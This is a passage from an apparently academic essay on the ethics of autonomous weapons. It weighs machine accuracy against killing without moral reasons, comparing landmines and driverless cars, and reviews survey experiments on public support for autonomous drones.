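The clever landmine raises the same choice. The 2015 paper concedes that such a mine would spare civilians but still be open to the paper's objection. Suppose that on a remote track, civilians would make up 20% of an ordinary mine's victims and 5% of a clever mine's, the same figures as for Danaher's soldier and machine. Anyone who would rather lay the clever mine must think that c is less than 0.15L, and should then also prefer the machine to the soldier.

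The authors might answer that replacing a soldier is worse than replacing an ordinary mine, because the soldier had moral reasons that were worth something and the mine had none. But that is a different objection, about losing good reasons, so it applies only when the soldier would have had them. It does not apply to Young's ordinary troops when they act from hatred or habit.

An army can also decide to lay no mines. Simpson and Müller cite wide agreement on the 1997 Ottawa Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, as evidence that states can give up a useful weapon. A clever mine may therefore be better than an ordinary one and still be wrong to use. Similarly, even if Danaher's machine is better than his soldier, it does not follow that the army should attack.

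Dombrovszki reports that the 2015 paper distinguishes driverless cars from autonomous weapons by their peaceful purpose and by how rarely they have to make decisions about life and death. The formula shows why that rarity matters. Suppose that over a certain distance human drivers kill ten people, while driverless cars kill two and once have to choose whom to hit. If L is now the badness of one death on the road, the cars are preferable as long as c is less than 8L. Even if making that one choice without moral reasons were as bad as killing several people, the cars would still be preferable. Danaher's machine makes a hundred such decisions to prevent fifteen wrongful targetings. Someone can therefore consistently accept the cars and reject the weapon.

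Dombrovszki objects that the comparison should count only accidental killings of civilians, because combatants are legitimate targets. He thinks the difference between cars and weapons is then slight. But the 2015 objection is that something is wrong with killing even a legitimate target if the killer has no moral reasons, so leaving those killings out assumes that the objection fails. He argues more convincingly that an army in a just war may use autonomous weapons to protect innocent people, which is as good a purpose as road safety.

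The authors could accept an objection that also ruled out driverless cars, because they want any machine that makes morally serious decisions to meet a high standard, and they find it plausible that no autonomous system could meet it. In the example, keeping the cars off the road for this reason would lead to eight more deaths, which is a lot to accept in order to avoid one decision made without moral reasons.

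### What people choose when they know the error rates

Surveys can show how much accuracy people would give up to avoid attacks made without moral reasons, though they cannot establish how bad such attacks are. When surveys simply ask people whether they support autonomous weapons, a majority is usually opposed. Horowitz tested how firm this opposition was by telling some Americans that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives or would protect American troops. Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) reports that this information affected support.

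Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka, in *Algorithmic Aversion?*, varied the error rates. In June 2022 they asked 999 American adults to imagine a UN-backed operation against Boko Haram, an armed group in Nigeria. The commander suspects that there is a training camp in a village and can attack it with either a remotely piloted drone or an autonomous one. The researchers randomly divided the participants into five groups. One group was told nothing about the drones' accuracy, two were told that both drones were equally likely to mistake civilians for insurgents, and two were told that the piloted drone was more likely to do so, one by a small margin and the other by a large one.

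Only 7% of participants who had no information about accuracy chose the autonomous drone. Telling people that the risks were equal doubled the odds that they would choose it, and telling them that the piloted drone was slightly riskier multiplied those odds by another ten. Starting from 7%, these increases would imply about 13% and then about 60%. A much larger difference in risk produced no significant further increase.

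Much of the initial opposition seems to have come from beliefs about accuracy. Another 300 Americans guessed, on average, that the risk of misidentification was about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the piloted one. But those who thought the risks were equal still tended to prefer the pilot, so accuracy was not the only reason. Some participants in the main experiment wrote that people have compassion, or can make a moral choice not to fire. In a further survey of 1,037 Americans, 41% considered killing by a computer program less ethical than killing by a human pilot, although 71% saw no difference in human dignity.

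To test whether people were also worried about responsibility, the researchers told one of the two equal-risk groups that military officers would be held accountable for unlawful deaths. This made no significant difference. A month later, they questioned 836 of the original participants about dignity, asking for example whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. Those with stronger concerns were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but even they seemed willing to set their concerns aside when the drone was safer for civilians.

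These results may not carry over to a choice between a machine and infantry, because people were choosing between two drones, both of which keep the attacker's own troops safe. However, the results do not seem peculiar to Americans. *Mind over Metal*, by the same three researchers and Anja Dahlmann, describes a similar experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* reports that people in all four countries responded similarly to information about risk. Support was higher overall in China, and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state made no significant difference.

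Most of the Americans in the 2022 experiment seem to have preferred a human pilot only until they learned that the pilot would kill more civilians. They do not seem to have weighed accuracy against moral reasons as the formula does, because then a large difference in risk should have persuaded many more of them than a small one. A substantial minority preferred the pilot even when the difference was large, perhaps because they think it very bad for a machine to decide whom to kill, or because they did not believe the figures.
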